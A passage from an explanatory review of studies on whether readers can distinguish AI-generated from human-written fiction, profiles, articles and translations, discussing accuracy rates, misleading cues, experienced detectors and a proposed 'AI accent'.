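*Bot or not*, a study of short stories by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), has a better design. In two of its experiments, 905 adults read both a human-written and a generated story and guessed where each came from. They did no better than chance. The Chinese newspaper 新京报 reported accuracy of about 40% in one experiment and 52% in the other (*国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎*, 2026). Some coverage gave only the lower figure, including The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

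People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. In a separate experiment, participants rated generated stories as better written and more absorbing than human ones, though they also rated any story higher when told that a person wrote it. Weisberg's explanation in The Star is that people underestimate what AI can do because they think creative writing requires emotional understanding and lived experience. Clark and colleagues suspected that their examples helped most with stories for the same reason.

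The main weakness is that the research used only six stories, three by people and three that an AI system had based on them. Testing hundreds of readers can show precisely how hard those six are to judge, but not how hard generated fiction is to judge in general. A single text can be very misleading, as with Brown and colleagues' article about the Methodist Church. Differences between texts, or between languages, might also explain why the Hungarian readers did so much better.

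The Czech and news experiments used no model newer than GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. The novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) used a later model, ChatGPT 5, in an informal test on a blog. Lawrence and three other professional authors each wrote a short story, and ChatGPT 5 supplied four more. AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* reports that the 964 readers were right about three of the eight stories on average, while guessing would have given four. Lawrence doesn't claim the test was rigorous. At least one reader voted on each story before reading the others, and later had second thoughts.

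Generated fiction contains signs that readers could use to identify it. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in how stories are told, leaving aside word choice and sentence structure. They analysed more than 50,000 generated stories and, as 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* reports, found that these tend to over-explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot, while human stories move around more in time and leave the characters' choices more morally ambiguous. The study did not test ordinary readers, and a tendency across thousands of stories may be hard to notice in one or two. Still, the finding makes it less likely that Sears and Weisberg's readers failed because the stories contained no signs.

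Readers do clearly better than chance with some other kinds of text. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants judged whether a person or a model had written short justifications for moral and non-moral choices. They were consistently more accurate than chance, though below 75%. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* (2025), readers correctly identified the source of 83.1% of the answers. Like most of the readers in these studies, they still leaned towards "human", mistaking 48 of 160 chatbot answers for a specialist's but only six of 160 specialists' answers for a chatbot's.

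## The case that readers trust the wrong signs

Jakesch and colleagues argue that most of people's ideas about how a machine writes are wrong, and that the wrong ideas undo the benefit of the right ones. They base this on six experiments in which 4,600 people read self-descriptions from online profiles.

Each of the three main experiments used one kind of profile, from Airbnb hosts, users of the dating site OkCupid or freelancers on the site Guru. To generate matching profiles, Jakesch and colleagues fine-tuned two models, or trained them further, on real profiles of the same kind. They used about 29,000 Airbnb profiles for the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, and about 60,000 dating profiles or 37,000 freelance ones for a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The Airbnb profiles were 30 to 60 words long and the others 60 to 90. Each participant rated 12 or 16 profiles, half of them generated,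 on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted "not sure" as suspicion.

Readers of the Airbnb profiles were right 52.2% of the time. In the dating experiment, half the participants could earn $3 on top of a $1.40 fee by getting at least nine of their 12 profiles right, and they scored 51.6%. In the freelance experiment, half the participants learned after each profile whether they had been right, and they scored 51.2%. Neither group did better than the people without a bonus or feedback. Twelve short profiles may be too few to learn from, since the Czech readers who improved with feedback saw 17 pairs of longer texts. Readers' technical knowledge and the time they took made no difference.

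The slight agreement between readers, a kappa of 0.07, suggested that they shared some cues, and Jakesch and colleagues set out to find them.

### What readers called generated, and what was

Jakesch and colleagues began by asking participants to explain one of their judgements. Of 800 explanations, 40% were about content, 28% about grammar and 24% about tone. Participants took family stories and a warm tone as signs of a human author. They disagreed about mistakes, citing them as a sign of a machine in 7% of the explanations and as a sign of a person in 5%. Clark and colleagues' readers had also relied heavily on grammar and style.

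People don't always know why they made a judgement, so Jakesch and colleagues also looked for cues in the profiles. They measured about 180 features, such as word length and the share of words about family. They recruited another 1,300 crowdworkers to mark profiles as nonsensical, repetitive or grammatically flawed, because a program could not reliably measure these qualities.

They then fitted two regressions on the 15 most relevant features, one to predict which profiles readers called generated and the other to predict which profiles were actually generated. Readers used a feature correctly if it raised both predictions or lowered both.

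Both regressions give odds ratios. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 50% chance means odds of 1. An odds ratio is the number by which the odds are multiplied when a text has a feature, or has more of it. With a ratio of 1.47, odds of 1 become 1.47, and the probability rises from 50% to about 60%. A ratio of 1.08 would raise it from 50% to only about 52%. Ratios below 1 lower the probability, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

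| Feature of the profile | Odds ratio for being called generated | Odds ratio for being generated |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Nonsense | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Grammatical errors | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 |

Readers were right to treat repetition and nonsense as signs of generated text, but they drew the wrong conclusion from four other cues. They were more suspicious of profiles with errors, unusual word pairs or long words, although people had written most of those profiles. Contractions made them less suspicious, but were more common in the generated profiles. First-person pronouns and family words made readers think a person had written the profile, but these were about equally common in human-written and generated profiles.

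All the ratios in the first column are close to 1, so no single cue influenced readers much. Even the valid cues can have helped very little. For example, crowdworkers marked 12.7% of the generated profiles as repetitive and 7.1% of the human ones. Repetition raised a reader's suspicion by only about two points, so it can have added only a fraction of a point to accuracy. All the features together predicted readers' answers 57.6% of the time, while always predicting "human" would have been right about 54% of the time. Jakesch and colleagues call the mistaken cues a partial explanation for the poor scores. From these figures, it seems that a good part of the problem was that readers made little use of the valid cues.

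### A rule that beat the readers

Jakesch and colleagues also had to show that the profiles contained usable signs, because otherwise no choice of cues could have helped. They tested a simple rule that labelled a profile as generated if at least a third of the crowdworkers who checked it marked it as nonsensical or repetitive. The rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the participants who judged the source directly.

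The comparison isn't quite fair, because the rule pools the marks of two or three people and the 51.7% is for individuals. Individual crowdworkers marked 13.6% of generated profiles as nonsensical and 12.7% as repetitive, against 9.6% and 7.1% of human ones. If the two kinds of mark were independent, a person who applied the rule to their own marks alone would flag about 25% of generated profiles and 16% of human ones, for an accuracy of about 54%. Pooling therefore probably accounts for more than half of the seven-point gap.

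Pooling the direct judgements would not have closed that gap, however. If three readers are each right 51.7% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right only about 52.5% of the time. The argument therefore holds in a weaker form: ordinary people could see signs in the profiles, but a single reader who used only those signs would have gained two or three percentage points of accuracy.

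The other three experiments tested whether the cues could predict new readers' judgements. Jakesch and colleagues generated many profiles and used the earlier judgements to pick those most likely to seem human. New participants judged these to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for real profiles and 51.6% for ordinary generated ones. One of the selected freelance profiles opens with "I am a mother of three and a grandmother of two" and later mentions making people laugh.

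This is good evidence that readers share mistaken ideas and that someone could exploit them. It is less clear which ideas matter most, because the selected profiles could differ from the rest in several ways. Jakesch and colleagues also point out that family stories don't require a more intelligent model, so text that seems more human doesn't necessarily come from a more capable one.

### An "AI accent"

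Jakesch and colleagues propose to remedy this by changing how models write. A model could avoid the informal language that people associate with humans, or write in a recognisable dialect, which they call an "AI accent". Readers could then trust their intuitions without learning anything new. They prefer this to written notices, since people tend to ignore those, and it would be odd to attach one to every message that a phone has autocorrected.

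An accent would help only where the people who build and use a model want readers to recognise it. A fraudster could choose a model without one, and readers who relied on the accent might then be easier to fool.

Jakesch and colleagues limit their findings to the models and beliefs of the time, and accept that both may change. They think people's intuitions about machine writing are unlikely to become accurate on their own. But chatbot writing has since developed something like an accent, apparently without anyone planning it, and some readers know it well.

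### Five people who write with chatbots

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* gives the strongest evidence that readers trust the wrong signs. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer collected 150 non-fiction articles from eight American publications and had a model write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. Readers judged the articles in five rounds of 60, without seeing the titles or receiving feedback, and wrote a paragraph explaining each decision.

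Four readers in the first round had little or no experience of writing with language models, though one of them used chatbots every day for other things. They caught 56.7% of the generated articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, for an accuracy of about 52%. Yet their average confidence was 4 out of 5.

The other five readers often used language models for writing or editing. In the same round they caught 92.7% of the generated articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones, for an accuracy of about 94%. Over all five rounds, their majority vote misclassified one article in 300. That is far better than the accuracy of Ippolito and colleagues' best readers, which was about 85%.

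The inexperienced readers made some of the same mistakes as Jakesch and colleagues' participants. They took any unusual or "fancy" word as a sign of a machine and thought people were more likely than machines to use correct grammar. They also flagged human articles for their neutral tone. The experienced readers knew that people make more grammatical errors than models do. When they mentioned vocabulary, they pointed to particular words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed predictable sentence patterns, cheerful but vague conclusions, and quotations that all sounded alike.

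Most of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude mentioned someone called Emily or Sarah, but only one of the five readers noticed the names. The readers relied on different signs, so one could catch what another missed, which helps explain why the vote was so accurate. The signs could also mislead them. When they wrongly flagged a human article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the author had used a word such as "delve".

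One of the five readers did well until the fourth round, then caught only 16.7% of o1-pro's articles. This reader treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used plenty of both. Participants in Jakesch and colleagues' study had made the same mistake with contractions. In the last round, where o1-pro had instructions to avoid the known signs, the same reader caught none of the generated articles, while each of the other four still caught at least 86.7%.

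Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer's choice of readers also affects the result. One person from their first group of five did very well, so they recruited ten more people with a similar background. Only four of the ten passed both a short trial and the full first round, where the pass mark was 90%. The trial used articles that most of the first group had got wrong, so failing it doesn't prove that someone was a poor judge. But the 94% comes from the first round, which was also used to select the readers. In the four later rounds, the original reader and the four recruits averaged about 90%. The study shows that some people who write with chatbots are excellent detectors, but it gives less evidence of how common they are. It also covers only one genre, edited American journalism.

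Experience may matter more now than it did when Jakesch and colleagues ran their main experiments. ChatGPT had not yet come out, so probably few of their participants had much practice with generated text. People who ask a chatbot for a draft know where it came from, so everyday use gives them labelled examples, as a training exercise would. The texts also differed. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer's articles were about ten times as long as the profiles and came from chatbots with a style of their own, whereas Jakesch and colleagues had trained their models to imitate the same human-written profiles that participants compared with the generated ones.

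### Expert readers in nine languages

In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested 19 readers, all with experience in language-model research, on texts in their native languages. The texts came from 16 collections in nine languages and included news, student essays and answers to questions. The readers averaged 87.6% accuracy over nearly 9,000 examples.

Most of the examples were pairs with one human and one generated text. Under the standard model used earlier for the Czech experiment, 87.6% on pairs corresponds to about 79% on single texts. On the two tasks that used single texts, accuracy was 80.0% for Russian academic summaries and 50.1% for Arabic tweets. The reader of Vietnamese Wikipedia articles scored only 50.7% on pairs. However, three readers of Chinese student essays averaged 97% when one, both or neither of the texts could be human, so knowing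 that exactly one text was generated can't explain all the high scores.

Wang and colleagues report that human authors included more concrete details, such as names, dates and figures, and more local culture, and that their texts varied more in length, structure and mood. Generated texts also had superficial signs, often bullet points and formatting symbols, and sometimes a switch to another language partway through. When the readers rewrote the models' instructions to reduce the differences they had noticed, average accuracy fell to 72.5%. Readers who do very well by relying on formatting can therefore become less accurate when the prompt changes.

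### Which signs readers use in 2026

Newer studies also find that informed readers can do well. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one reader studied a guide to how the introductions of research articles build their argument, then judged 120 introductions, some written by Claude. The reader classified 108 correctly, mistaking six human introductions for generated ones and six generated introductions for human ones. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that two raters were highly successful at spotting generated survey answers, and that they agreed with an alpha of 0.718. The researchers think the raters could do this mainly because the people who used a chatbot had not tried to hide it, and they recommend human judgement "if only for the moment".

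Knowledge of a related subject is weaker evidence of skill. Loth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between accuracy and participants' self-reported familiarity with fake news. But nearly all the fragments in that study were machine-generated, so anyone inclined to answer "machine" would have scored well. The correlation may only mean that people familiar with fake news are more suspicious.

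Readers of literary translations easily mistake quality for a sign of human work. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 avid readers to compare excerpts of about 8,000 words from professional translations of recent novels with versions by a system that used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The readers did not do clearly better than guessing, whether they judged excerpts singly or in pairs. They classified 34 of 60 single excerpts correctly, and after reading both versions they identified the machine translation in 17 of 30 comparisons.

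In 28 of the 30 comparisons, readers decided that the version they preferred was the human one. They preferred the human translation 19 times, so following their preference every time would have given them 19 correct answers. In the other two comparisons, readers preferred the human translation but mistook it for the machine's, once because of its dashes and once because its sentence structures seemed French, in a book translated from French.

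Ferstler and colleagues also compared the explanations given for right and wrong answers. Popular beliefs about AI, such as that it uses more dashes or avoids swearing, appeared in five of the 17 explanations for right answers and five of the 13 for wrong ones. Emotional tone was a worse guide, cited for two right answers and five wrong ones. Overly literal phrasing was more useful, cited for six right answers and three wrong ones, but these numbers are too small to rank the cues with any confidence. Many of the signs found in generated fiction were also missing from the test, because a human author had supplied the plot and characters of both versions.

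Outside experiments, people don't agree on what AI writing sounds like. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 74 students in Vermont and examined 11,882 warning labels that Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they suspected of containing generated text. About half of the labels gave a reason. The students associated AI with neutral, unemotional writing, while the editors were suspicious of enthusiasm and promotional language.

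Morgenstern and colleagues attribute the contradiction to context. People become suspicious when a text doesn't suit its setting, and an encyclopedia is supposed to be neutral. The study did not check whether the suspicions were correct. Both groups could be right if chatbots use a similar tone everywhere, but a cue that works on Wikipedia might then fail in a student's essay. The editors' reasons also aren't independent observations, because three editors placed about 70% of the labels and a growing share of the reasons cited only an external community page, not a feature of the text.

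For some people, "AI-generated" has also become a general insult. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, found that reviewers suspected AI authorship in 4.4% of 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. For books about generative AI, the figure was 35.1%. Some reviewers used the phrase to mean shallow or formulaic. Others cited evidence that had little to do with style, such as chatbot responses copied into the text or an author who did not seem to exist.
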